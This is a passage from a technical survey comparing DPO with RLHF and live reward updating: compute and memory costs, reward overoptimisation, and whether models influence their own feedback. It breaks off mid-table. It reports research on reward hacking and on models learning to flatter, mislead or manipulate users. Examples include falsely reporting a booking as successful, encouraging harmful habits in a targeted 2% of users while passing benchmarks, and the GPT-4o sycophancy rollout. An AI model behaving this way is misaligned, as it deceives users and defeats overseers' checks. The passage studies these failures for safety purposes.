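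| Responses generated per label | 2, or none with an existing dataset | 2 with human labels, often more with a model as judge | 2, plus unlabelled ones during reinforcement learning | 32 in the DeepMind algorithm |
| Settings to tune | Learning rate and β | The same, plus sampling and how often to refresh the data | Settings for the reward model, the policy, the KL penalty and any critic | The same as RLHF, plus the balance between reward and policy updates |
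| Annotators available during training | No | Yes, unless a model judges | No | Yes |
| What can fail | Stored pairs don't suit the policy | The judge is wrong, or responses become short and brittle | The reward model goes stale | Bad labels reach the policy at once, or quality collapses |

### Models in memory

*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) lists the four networks that PPO typically loads: the policy, the reward model, the reference model and the critic, which predicts future reward. PPO trains only the policy and the critic.

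A model in training needs far more memory than a frozen one. In a common set-up, each parameter of a frozen model takes 2 bytes. During training it takes about 16, because the computer also stores its gradient, a more precise copy and two running averages. If every model has 8 billion parameters, this rule of thumb gives the following totals:

| Method | In training | Frozen or averaged | Memory |
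|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with stored reference probabilities | Policy | None | 128 GB |
| DPO with the reference model loaded | Policy | Reference model | 144 GB |
| RLOO or GRPO | Policy | Reference model, reward model | 160 GB |
| PPO | Policy, critic | Reference model, reward model | 288 GB |
| Live updating without a critic | Policy, reward model | Moving average of the policy | 272 GB |

Generating and processing the text also takes memory. An H100, a widely used GPU (the type of chip that trains these models), typically has 80 GB of memory.

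RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) and GRPO avoid the need for a critic by comparing several responses to the same prompt. If four responses score 1, 2, 3 and 6, RLOO compares the score of 6 with the average of the other three, which is 2, while GRPO compares it with the average of all four, which is 3. Both methods save memory but must generate several responses per prompt.

Removing the critic didn't reduce quality in Ahmadian and colleagues' tests. With GPT-4 as the judge, RLOO with four responses per prompt won 77.9% of comparisons on a summarisation task, compared with 67.6% for PPO and 66.6% for DPO. In one dialogue test, PPO won only 32.0%, but its responses averaged 16 tokens, so that run may have been badly tuned.

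Offline DPO can also train without the reference model in memory. The reference model's log-probability for a stored response never changes, so developers can calculate it once before training, save it and unload the model. Lambert puts the saving at half of peak memory, but by the rule of thumb above it is only 11%, because the optimiser's data take up most of the memory. This doesn't work for online DPO, which generates its responses during training.

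### Settings and trial runs

DPO has few settings, but poor choices can cancel its benefit. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 combinations of learning rate and β on a 4-billion-parameter model. It estimated that the best version would beat the worst 84.5% of the time, and the worst settings left the model worse than it was before DPO. Loss on held-out pairs was a poor guide to chat quality. For the smallest model, the settings with the lowest loss gave the worst chat results.

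Mahadik and colleagues found that settings which worked for one dataset or model size didn't reliably work for another. This could be a problem for online DPO, whose data change throughout training, but they tested only fixed datasets. They could often identify promising settings from the first 20–30% of a run, so tuning can take less compute.

PPO is harder to tune because it adds the critic's settings and limits on the size of each policy update. According to *RLHF Workflow*, a full search of these settings is generally infeasible for large language models. Live updating also requires balancing how fast the reward model learns against how fast the policy learns. In the DeepMind experiments, omitting one small constant made the policy collapse.

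Trial runs can cost far more than the final one. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, measured the computing behind the open Olmo 3 models. The final DPO runs took 1,947 GPU-hours, while DPO experiments and failed runs took 65,322, or 97% of the total. (One GPU-hour is one GPU running for an hour.)

Reinforcement learning took much more compute than DPO for the 32-billion-parameter chat model. The final reinforcement learning run took 5,706 GPU-hours, compared with 775 for the final DPO run. The reinforcement learning run used checkable rewards, so it didn't need a learned reward model or have to wait for human feedback. Even so, across the project, the GPUs that updated the policy spent about 75% of their time waiting for model responses. The DPO figure excludes the compute used to generate the training data, so it understates the total compute DPO needs.

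### The computing behind each label

The DeepMind algorithm generates 2,048 responses for every 64 labels, or 32 per label, compared with two for offline DPO. This doesn't make it 16 times as expensive, because generation is only part of the work. The formulas in *mSFT* (2026) count about two calculations per parameter to generate a token and six to train on one. Scoring a token also takes about two. If all the models are the same size and all the responses the same length, the work per label is as follows, in units of one calculation per parameter per token of a response:

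| Work | Offline DPO | DeepMind's online version |
|---|---|---|
| Generate responses | 4 | 64 |
| Score them with the reward model | 0 | 64 |
| Calculate reference or moving-average probabilities | 4 | 16 |
| Train the policy | 12 | 48 |
| Train the reward model | 0 | 12 |
| Total | 20 | 204 |

The online version therefore needs about ten times as much computing per label. If it needed a tenth of the labels, the total computing would be about the same. Asghari and colleagues did measure a tenfold saving in labels, but against a method other than DPO.

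### A budget for 20,000 labels

At 64 labels per round, 20,000 labels take about 313 rounds. Assuming, for illustration, that people return each batch in ten minutes and each comparison takes two minutes, the labelling alone takes about 52 hours and requires 13 people working at the same time.

*Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on the Swiss open models, describes training an 8-billion-parameter model with online DPO in under 12 hours on 24 nodes (groups of GPUs). The run generated about 2.9 million responses, and another model scored them all. Assuming four GPUs per node, this took at most 1,152 GPU-hours. At the same rate, the 641,000 responses in the live run would take about 250 GPU-hours, or six minutes per round on eight GPUs.

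The eight GPUs would then spend ten minutes of each round waiting for labels. This adds 417 GPU-hours, more than the computing takes, and brings the total to about 670. A similar estimate for a 70-billion-parameter model on 64 GPUs is about 5,600 GPU-hours.

SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026) lists Amazon's reserved capacity at $5.97 an hour. At $2.35 to $5.97 an hour, the live run costs about $1,600–4,000 for the smaller model and $13,200–33,400 for the larger one.

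Dividing this cost by the number of labels saved gives the break-even price of a label. Above that price, live updating costs less overall:

| Labels needed offline for the same quality | Labels saved | Break-even price, 8 billion parameters | Break-even price, 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22,000 | 2,000 | $0.79–2.00 | $6.58–16.72 |
| 40,000 | 20,000 | $0.08–0.20 | $0.66–1.67 |
| 200,000 | 180,000 | $0.01–0.02 | $0.07–0.19 |

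These figures treat offline training as free, so the true break-even prices are somewhat lower. They also leave out tuning and engineers' pay.

An annotator who earns $20 an hour and takes two minutes per choice (again an assumption) costs $0.67 per label. At that price, if live updating halves the number of labels, it easily pays off for the smaller model but roughly breaks even at best for the larger one. An expert who earns $100 an hour and takes 15 minutes per choice costs $25 per label, so even a small saving in labels would cover the cost of computing, but no expert could return a batch in ten minutes.

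Annotators are also paid while they wait for the GPUs. For the smaller model, 13 people would each wait about 32 hours, which costs roughly $8,200 at $20 an hour. That is at least twice the GPU bill, and it adds about $0.41 to the break-even price per label if the method saves 20,000 labels.

Developers could avoid much of this waiting by training on one batch while people label the next. The labelled responses would then come from a slightly older policy. Lanchantin and colleagues' results with DPO suggest that a short delay does little harm, but Asghari and colleagues didn't test a delay.

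### Keeping a live pipeline under control

With a frozen reward model, developers can check every label before any affects the policy. In the DeepMind schedule, a label affects the policy within the same round, so developers have to check labels during training. If a second person repeats one label in ten, there will be about 64 repeats every ten rounds. If the true agreement rate is 73%, as it was for InstructGPT, the rate measured from those repeats will usually fall between 62% and 84%. Narrowing the range to about 3.5 points either way takes 100 rounds, nearly a third of the run. Hidden questions with known answers could reveal a careless annotator sooner.

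Developers also need to record which version of the reward function produced each score. The absolute level of a learned reward has no meaning, so a rising average score across versions doesn't show that the policy is improving. Rescoring a fixed set of responses after each update shows how the reward function has changed.

A saved version should include the policy, the reward model, the state of both optimisers, the labels used so far and the software configuration. The 70-billion-parameter Apertus model shows why the configuration matters. Its developers dropped a final training stage from the release because it had made the model worse at mathematics. After the release, they traced the fault to different tokenizer settings in two training stages, and training was stable once they corrected the settings.

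Before each release, developers need tests that don't rely on the live reward, since a faulty reward would also give high scores to the behaviour it had encouraged. Cursor, for example, runs coding tests within its five-hour cycle. Frequent releases leave less time for such tests and for people to examine the responses.

If a release goes wrong, developers have to restore both the old policy and the old reward model, remove the bad labels and repeat the later rounds. If they restored only the policy, the faulty reward model would push it in the same direction again.

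Periodic retraining makes this easier because each round starts from the initial models, so it is enough to remove the bad labels before the next round. But each round also retrains on all the earlier data. With eight rounds of equal size, the models train on one batch, then two, and so on up to eight, for a total of 36 batches instead of eight. Splitting the same data into 16 rounds raises the total to the equivalent of 68 of those batches.

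### How much of DPO's simplicity remains?

Online DPO keeps DPO's simple loss and has no critic, but it needs a system to generate responses and a person or model to judge them. For the smaller Apertus model, a third of the nodes ran only the judge, a model with 27 billion parameters. The policy generated 12 responses to each prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones formed the preference pair.

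The added work of online DPO improved the score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. The supervised model scored 80.2% before preference training. It scored 86.1% after online DPO, 80.0% after offline DPO, and 85.8% after reinforcement learning with automatic checks. But online DPO alone made the 70-billion-parameter model's responses short and brittle, so the developers had to train it with offline DPO first, which meant two preference stages instead of one.

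Iterative DPO with a reward model as the judge, as in *RLHF Workflow*, needs the same three models as RLOO: a policy, a reference model and a reward model. The two methods then differ mostly in how they turn the scores into updates. Using human labels removes the reward model, but training then has to wait for people, as it does with live reward updating.

### What recent models use

Several recent open models combine DPO with reinforcement learning. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes supervised training, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. Apertus 1.5 reverses the last two steps. In both cases, DPO handles general preferences and reinforcement learning handles tasks whose answers a program can check, so neither training process replaces DPO with classic RLHF.

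*Jais 2* (2026) describes a family of Arabic-centred models that used DPO for preference training, with no external reward model. It also lists Qwen 3, Llama 4 and Phi-4 among the models that used DPO as a key stage.

Other projects still use learned reward models. *CharacterFlywheel* describes how Meta repeatedly refitted them for its chat characters. Most of these reports concern open models, so they don't show how common each method is among closed ones. For Apertus 1.5, another language model supplied the preference labels, which avoided the wait for annotators.

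## Does updating the reward stop a model from exploiting its errors?

A learned reward always contains some errors, and training makes the responses that benefit from them more common. Eventually, true quality stalls or falls while the score keeps rising, a problem researchers call overoptimisation. New feedback can correct the errors that a policy has begun to exploit, so updating the reward should delay overoptimisation. Experiments suggest that it does, but updating alone hasn't eliminated the problem.

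### How quality rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how a policy exploits a reward model's errors. They used a simulated judge because human labels would have cost too much. The judge, which they called the "gold" reward model, had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT project. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of them. They then trained a policy on a smaller model's scores and tracked how the gold model scored its responses.

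For policies trained with PPO, the gold score followed the curve

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and log is the natural logarithm. The constant α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how quickly the improvement wears off. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.3, the gold score peaks at 3.09 when d is about 10.3. By d = 20 it has fallen to 2.03, and by d = 28 the gain is gone.

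Gao and colleagues link the two constants, α and β, to different kinds of error. If a score is true quality plus random noise, picking high-scoring responses favours those whose scores were raised by noise, so quality rises more slowly than the score, which lowers α. The decline in quality comes mostly from β, which reflects errors on responses unlike any in the reward model's training data.

In these experiments, a policy trained with a KL penalty scored no better at any given distance from its starting point than one trained without it. The penalty kept the policy closer to that starting point, as stopping training early would. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

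### What retraining should add

Suppose the policy covers the same total distance in k equal stages, with a newly trained reward model for each stage. Gao and colleagues calculate that the final gold score becomes

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Retraining therefore adds βd log k. The gain arises because each stage goes back to the steep early part of the curve. With the same illustrative values and d = 20:

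| Rounds | Distance per round | Gain per round | Final gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (frozen reward model) | 20 | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| 2 | 10 | 3.09 | 6.18 |
| 4 | 5 | 2.59 | 10.34 |
| 8 | 2.5 | 1.81 | 14.50 |

The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. The second assumption is reasonable if the policy keeps moving in one direction. If it took four steps of 5 in unrelated directions, it would end up only about 10 from the start.

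Even under these assumptions, retraining doesn't reduce the losses from random noise, because α stays the same. The formula fails when the stages are very short. For the roughly 3,000 updates in the DeepMind online schedule, it would give a score of 50, although even a policy with no decline (β = 0) would reach only 20. The formula therefore can't predict how well continuous updating works.

### Four rounds in practice

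Gao and colleagues didn't test repeated rounds. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, did so with a policy of 410 million parameters, reward models of 70 or 160 million, and a gold model of 7 billion. In each of four rounds, the latest policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 prompts and the gold model labelled the pairs. The researchers then trained a new reward model and ran 6,000 steps of PPO. They repeated most versions with eight random seeds and compared three design choices:

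| Choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons used to train the reward model | All rounds pooled, a sample from every round, or the latest round only | Pooling worked best |
| Reward for the policy | Latest reward model, or a combination of all of them | Little difference with the smaller reward models |
| Starting point for the policy | Original checkpoint, latest policy, or a blend | The original checkpoint was most robust |

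The gap between the learned and gold rewards narrowed with each round when the data was pooled and the policy restarted. Gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four. In the first round, the gold score dropped below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth, it stayed positive at that divergence with all three ways of handling the data.

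Pooling helped partly by providing more data, since the fourth reward model had four times as much as the first. But fresh data also helped by itself. A reward model trained only on the latest round still prevented the collapse, with no more data than the first model had.

Average scores did not show all of the remaining error. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of learned and gold scores, and found that they diverged again in every round when the policy moved far from its starting point.

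### Restarting or carrying on

Policies that continued from the previous round did worst. They overoptimised again in the second round, and their average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth, even though each round used a new reward model. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in the responses, which Anthropic tried to limit by deploying several snapshots at once.

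Blending the parameters of the old and new policies worked better. The average improved steadily, but the runs that had overoptimised badly did not recover.

These results count against continuous updating, which never restarts the policy. Gao and colleagues' formula also assumes that each round starts from the previous round's final policy, which was the least reliable option here. Restarting discards both the good and bad behaviour the policy has learned, so only the reward model retains information from earlier rounds. This is probably one reason pooling mattered, since a restarted policy could rediscover an old exploit if the reward model were no longer trained on the comparisons that exposed it.

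However, the policies that failed to recover had trained for 6,000 steps on each reward model before anyone corrected it. The DeepMind online schedule corrects the reward model after every 64 choices, so the policy has much less time to exploit an error. That schedule worked without restarts, although it needed the small constant ε. Neither experiment varied the time between corrections while keeping the restart rule the same, so it isn't clear whether frequent updates make restarts unnecessary.

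### DPO overoptimises too

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but its results follow a similar curve. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related losses, IPO and SLiC, each with seven values of β. As the policies moved away from the reference model, their win rates, judged by GPT-4, rose and then fell. With a weak KL constraint, the largest models usually peaked after training on only a quarter of the data.

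Gao and colleagues' curve fitted these win rates well. IPO and larger models were less prone to overoptimisation. Correcting for response length changed the trade-off but didn't remove the decline. As in Tang and colleagues' tests, the implicit reward's accuracy predicted response quality poorly, and so did the loss.

Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to DPO's weak control over responses that no comparison covers. In a toy task with a single preference pair, training with each of the three losses moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data. Later work has improved the curve without eliminating this cause. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) adjusts the penalty's strength during training, and its best policy beat ordinary DPO's best.

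All of these DPO runs used fixed datasets, so the fair comparison is with RLHF on a frozen reward model. Online DPO can also get new labels for the responses that a policy has begun to overproduce. Tang and colleagues found that online policies generally did better than offline ones at the same KL divergence. But Wolf and colleagues say that research on repeated data collection for DPO has mostly been about how many labels it needs, so DPO has no close equivalent of their four-round test.

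### Larger models find new exploits

Overoptimisation also occurs in much larger policies. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to reply as a counsellor and, separately, to write stories. When the reward model was frozen, its scores kept rising while quality on outside benchmarks peaked and then fell. By the end, about 60% of the counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic".

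Dynalize is a remedy that keeps the reward model but changes the total reward during training. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 recent responses and can add a penalty for a habit that the reward model seems to reward. A second language model checks every response and subtracts 0.5 for each penalty that applies. The system drops a penalty once the habit has disappeared.

| Reward | Counselling, best | Counselling, final | Stories, best | Stories, final |
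|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen reward model | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With live penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

GLM 5.2 both proposed the penalties and judged the counselling test, which could have favoured the method. But scores from a different judge, Kimi-K3, showed a similar final gap (4.06 against 3.54). The penalties can only counter a habit after it has appeared, so the word "okay" spread just as fast under Dynalize until a penalty covered it.

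Baldo and colleagues also retrained the reward model on the exploits they had found, adding about 15,000 pairs to the original 30,000. A new policy trained on this reward model still overoptimised, mostly through different exploits. The reward model's accuracy on test pairs had barely changed (from 78.5% to 78.6%), so measuring it would not have revealed that the model could still be exploited.

This is only weak evidence against retraining with human feedback, because the new pairs contained no new human judgements. The preferred response in each pair had triggered no penalty and had scored in the top quarter under the old reward model, so the labels could repeat that model's other errors. The researchers also retrained the reward model only once. Models can exploit human signals too, as Composer did by deliberately making invalid tool calls.

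Retraining may take several rounds to have much effect. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes a test in which RLHF amplified an unwanted bias in the policy's responses. The researchers restarted the policy in each round and pooled the comparisons, which GPT-4.1 labelled. The bias grew about as fast in the second and third rounds as in the first, and retraining did not substantially suppress it until the fifth. By then, the policy's win rate was also improving less.

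*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) reports that retraining the reward model can even reinforce its errors. The policy's responses determine what the next reward model learns from, but ordinary training ignores this effect. In the paper's small-scale tests, alignment collapse was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent what people wanted, a limitation that more labels can't fix. The proposed correction penalises the policy for steering the next reward model in its own favour. It prevented collapse in these tests and produced better responses from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

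### How much more data would help?

Another way to delay overoptimisation is to collect more comparisons before training starts. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. They mainly used the reward models to pick the best of up to 8,192 responses, rather than to train a policy. The largest achievable gain grew in line with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only about 25%.

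Their theory also limits the gain to a multiple of √K, where K is the KL divergence that developers allow. K should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If developers let the policy move further, they risk overoptimisation with no prospect of a larger gain.

The proof assumes that the pairs are chosen without knowledge of the rewards. A live pipeline breaks this assumption because its pairs come from a policy already trained on earlier labels. Aouad and colleagues leave this case to future work, so their law shows why a large initial dataset has limited value, but not how much better fresh comparisons would be.

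### Do several reward models protect each other?

An ensemble of reward models can reduce exploitation if its members make different mistakes. (The DeepMind algorithm uses disagreement among its 100 heads to choose questions, which is a separate purpose.) Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and compared three ways of combining their scores. In this invented example, one model badly overrates response A:

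| Response | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 5.0 | 2.60 | 1.90 | 1.88 |
| B | 2.2 from every model | 2.20 | 2.20 | 2.20 |

The mean still favours A, while the two more cautious rules favour B. In Coste and colleagues' PPO experiments with 25% of the labels deliberately wrong, the cautious rules prevented overoptimisation when combined with a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

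Like Tan and colleagues' pooled answers, an ensemble of reward models can't correct a mistake that every member makes. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found several exploits that survived for this reason. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately worked better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning, but neither kind eliminated the problem.

In the four-round experiment, Wolf and colleagues combined the reward models from successive rounds. When each model had 70 million parameters, averaging their scores did not significantly improve on using the latest model alone. When each had 160 million, using either the average or the lowest score gave results close to those from pooling the data.

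Updating an ensemble live also takes a lot of memory. Five separate 8-billion-parameter reward models take 80 GB when frozen and 640 GB in training, by the earlier rule of thumb. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists designs that need less memory, such as several scoring layers on one shared network or a single model made by averaging the parameters of several. Sharing more of the network saves more memory, but it also makes the ensemble's members more likely to share errors.

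### Frequent checks by a better judge

If the reward models share an error, a more reliable judge can still correct it. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained policies with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and found that 41–66% of the rise in learned reward had no matching rise in gold reward. The gold score levelled off instead of collapsing, which they attribute to the KL penalty. But a flat quality score doesn't rule out serious faults, as policies trained on one reward model invented details about nonexistent books, laws and companies in 97–100% of tests.

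The researchers then checked a random share of responses, replacing the learned reward with the gold reward and penalising the policy when the learned reward had been much too high. They kept the expected penalty constant, so a check that was ten times as likely carried a penalty one-tenth as large. Raising the share of responses checked from 2% to 20% increased the win rate by about 4 points, while rare checks with heavy penalties were barely better than no checks.

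Each main training run generated about 307,000 responses, so checking 20% of them would take some 61,000 judgements, compared with 6,100 at 2%. Choosing suspicious responses to check was no more effective per check than choosing at random. It also gave the policy a threshold to exploit, and Wang and colleagues found early signs that responses were clustering just below it.

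## Can a model influence the feedback that updates its reward?

New feedback corrects a reward only if the people who give it judge well. A model's responses can flatter or mislead the people judging them, and over time can change what those people want. The next update then fits the reward to feedback that the model has influenced.

### The child who chooses which parent to ask

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, studied agents that learn a reward function while maximising it. Their main example is a child who will become either a banker or a doctor and decides by asking one parent. The parent's answer determines the child's reward function. The banker reward is worth 10 points to the child and the doctor reward is worth 1.

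Suppose the child knows that the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor". The child can then choose its reward function by choosing which parent to ask, and the mother's answer gives it more reward. Armstrong and colleagues call this process riggable, meaning that the average reward function the agent ends up with depends on how it acts. The child would ask the mother even if doing so lost it a point under both reward functions, because 10 − 1 is still more than the 1 it would get by asking the father.

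Now suppose that each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other. Asking either one leads, on average, to half the banker reward plus half the doctor reward, so the process is unriggable. It is still influenceable, because the child's choice of whom to ask decides the outcome whenever the parents disagree. In an uninfluenceable process, facts about the world determine the reward function whatever the agent does. The process would be uninfluenceable if the parents always agreed, because asking either one would only reveal their shared answer.

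An agent can exploit a learning process that is unriggable but influenceable. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and its goal is for that colour to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two goals but not the colours, so that its goal becomes for its opponent to win. Each goal still has a 50% chance, but the agent gains by swapping because losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning one.

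Armstrong and colleagues tested the parent example in a small grid. The money is one step north of the start, the stethoscope one step south, the father one step west and the mother two steps east. The agent loses 0.1 points for each step. Until it asks someone, its reward weights the two careers equally. The researchers treated the mother's answer as correct.

| Parents' answers | Standard agent's behaviour | Reward it expects | True reward | True reward with the remedy |
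|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both say "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Mother says "banker", father says "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Always agree, either answer equally likely | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When both parents would say "doctor", the agent avoids asking, because the answer would replace the mixture with a reward worth at most 1. Without asking, it expects 4.9, which is half of 10 minus 0.1 for the step. When the mother always says "banker", the agent makes a pointless detour to ask her, because only asking turns the mixture into the full banker reward. Going straight to the money would have been better under both reward functions.

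### Asking what people would have said

The remedy in the last column makes the reward depend on a counterfactual. An agent that must maximise whatever reward someone writes in an envelope an hour from now can write the reward itself. If it must instead maximise what someone would have written if nobody had switched the agent on, tampering with the envelope gains it nothing. In the grid, the reward is the answer the mother would have given if the agent had gone straight to her, whether or not it does.

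This works in the grid because the designers can specify the default behaviour and the agent can work out what the mother would say. It is much harder to apply to a chatbot because nobody records what a user would have thought without the conversation. Also, the purpose of live reward updating is largely to collect opinions on responses that people would never have seen without the new policy.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a design in which the agent treats feedback as evidence about a fixed, intended reward. Under the paper's assumptions, the agent's only reason to affect the feedback is to make it more informative. RLHF instead trains the policy to maximise the learned score itself.

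Armstrong and colleagues concede that a process people can modify at run time will "almost certainly be riggable". To avoid this, designers would have to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". Live reward updating rules out that option because it is designed to let human feedback change the reward function later.

Offline DPO avoids rigging during training because the labels already exist, so the policy's responses can't alter them. The problem returns in online DPO if people label the new responses. If a fixed model labels them instead, the policy can exploit that model's errors but can't change its standards.

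### Does ordinary training plan that far ahead?

The agents in the grid choose actions partly for their effect on the reward function they will have later. Language-model training usually leaves this effect out, because each update uses only the current reward or label. Suppose a flattering response scores 0.2 less than a frank one today, but leads users to add 0.1 to each of the next 100 scores. Flattery would gain 9.8 points overall, but today's update makes it less likely because the update includes only the loss of 0.2. *MONA* (2025) deliberately applies a similar restriction by training agents without credit for the value of later steps.

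*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested how reliable this protection is. In one test, a learner predicts two numbers that both average zero, so zero is the best prediction for each, but predicting more than 0.5 for one of them makes the other easier to predict at the next step. Learners trained with ordinary gradient training did not exploit this. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs several learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Many learners then predicted more than 0.5, although the measure of success had not changed. Q-learning, the algorithm from the parent experiment, also sometimes failed a similar test.

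In a simulated news service, population-based training changed users' interests earlier, faster and more. Rotating the learners among separate copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence, solved the problem in the simple tests but not in the news service.

Chatbot developers also select among versions. If a company tests several policies on users for weeks and keeps the most popular, it could favour one that has changed its users, even if no single training update rewarded changing them. This is an inference from toy experiments that didn't include language models.

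A model can also affect a rating within a single step. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) considers an agent that can corrupt its own feedback. Suppose a useful action deserves a rating of 1, while pressing a button deserves 0 but adds 5 to the next rating. The agent gets a 5 for pressing the button, so even training that ignores all later rewards makes pressing it more likely.

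In their remedy, decoupled approval, the agent takes one action and asks for a rating of another, drawn independently from the same policy. The extra 5 points then go to whichever action is being rated, and their effect on the policy averages out to zero. Agents trained this way avoided tampering in a simulated 3D environment, while standard agents did not. The proof assumes that the corruption adds the same amount whichever action is rated. Flattery breaks that assumption because the amount it adds depends on the text the person is rating.

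Training on one batch at a time therefore does little to reward a model for influencing how its raters judge later responses. It still favours any response that raters approve of now, so an honest response has no advantage over a misleading one with the same rating.

### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of selection in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. In each round, the current version of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model talked with simulated users, who rated some conversations thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers then trained the model on these ratings with KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation). Like DPO, KTO has no separate reward model, but it learns from single ratings instead of pairs.

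| Conversation | Flaw in the feedback | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Users reward support for a harmful habit | Encourage the habit |
| Booking a trip | Users can't see that the booking failed | Report success, or discourage the trip |
| Advice on a risky act | Users who try it enjoy it at first and give higher ratings | Leave out the drawbacks |
| Politics | Users reward agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

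These behaviours appeared within a few rounds, even though the model had already had safety training. The conversations lasted only one or two turns, so the model didn't need long-term plans to learn the behaviours. Conversations of up to ten turns did not make the behaviours much worse, which Williams and colleagues attribute to unstable training.

The researchers also tested the therapy setting with only 2% of users willing to reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. With so few users affected, the model's scores on standard tests of sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity were no different from before training.

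Two safeguards had mixed results. The researchers added general safety data to each round, up to 75% of the total. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, but it improved the benchmark scores, so the model looked safer than it was. They also used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped claiming false successes and learned to talk users out of the trip instead, which is harder to detect.

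Language models played all the users. The researchers chose settings where they expected trouble, and they call the advice setting unrealistic. The 2% result makes this less of a weakness, because only a small minority of real users would need to give such feedback. Williams and colleagues also cite a study with human evaluators in which RLHF led models to mislead people about factual and coding questions.

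Paid annotators are harder to target, because a model usually has no information about who will judge its response. They are easier to target when they hold the conversations themselves, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did.

This experiment is close to online DPO, and it shows that a model can influence its feedback even without a reward model. A model trained with offline DPO would still learn whatever the stored ratings favour, but it couldn't try out new ways of pleasing people and then train on their reactions.

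### What happened with real users

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April to limit the damage, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

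OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes contributed to the problem, including better use of feedback and of ChatGPT's memory of users, and that each had looked beneficial by itself. The episode therefore doesn't show how much the ratings alone contributed.

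The checks before release also relied partly on users' approval. The update did well in automatic tests and in an A/B test, where users liked it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to let such concerns block a release even when test results are good. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT 4o sycophancy post mortem*, considers any use of thumbs-up data risky. The episode shows what happens when users' approval becomes part of the reward, but OpenAI withdrew the update within days, too soon to show what happens when a model changes its users over many rounds.

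Meta measured a similar effect more precisely. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict which responses from Meta's chatbot would receive a heart. They combined it with rewards for helpfulness and safety, and compared three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model, each on at least a million prompts from real users:

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
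|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
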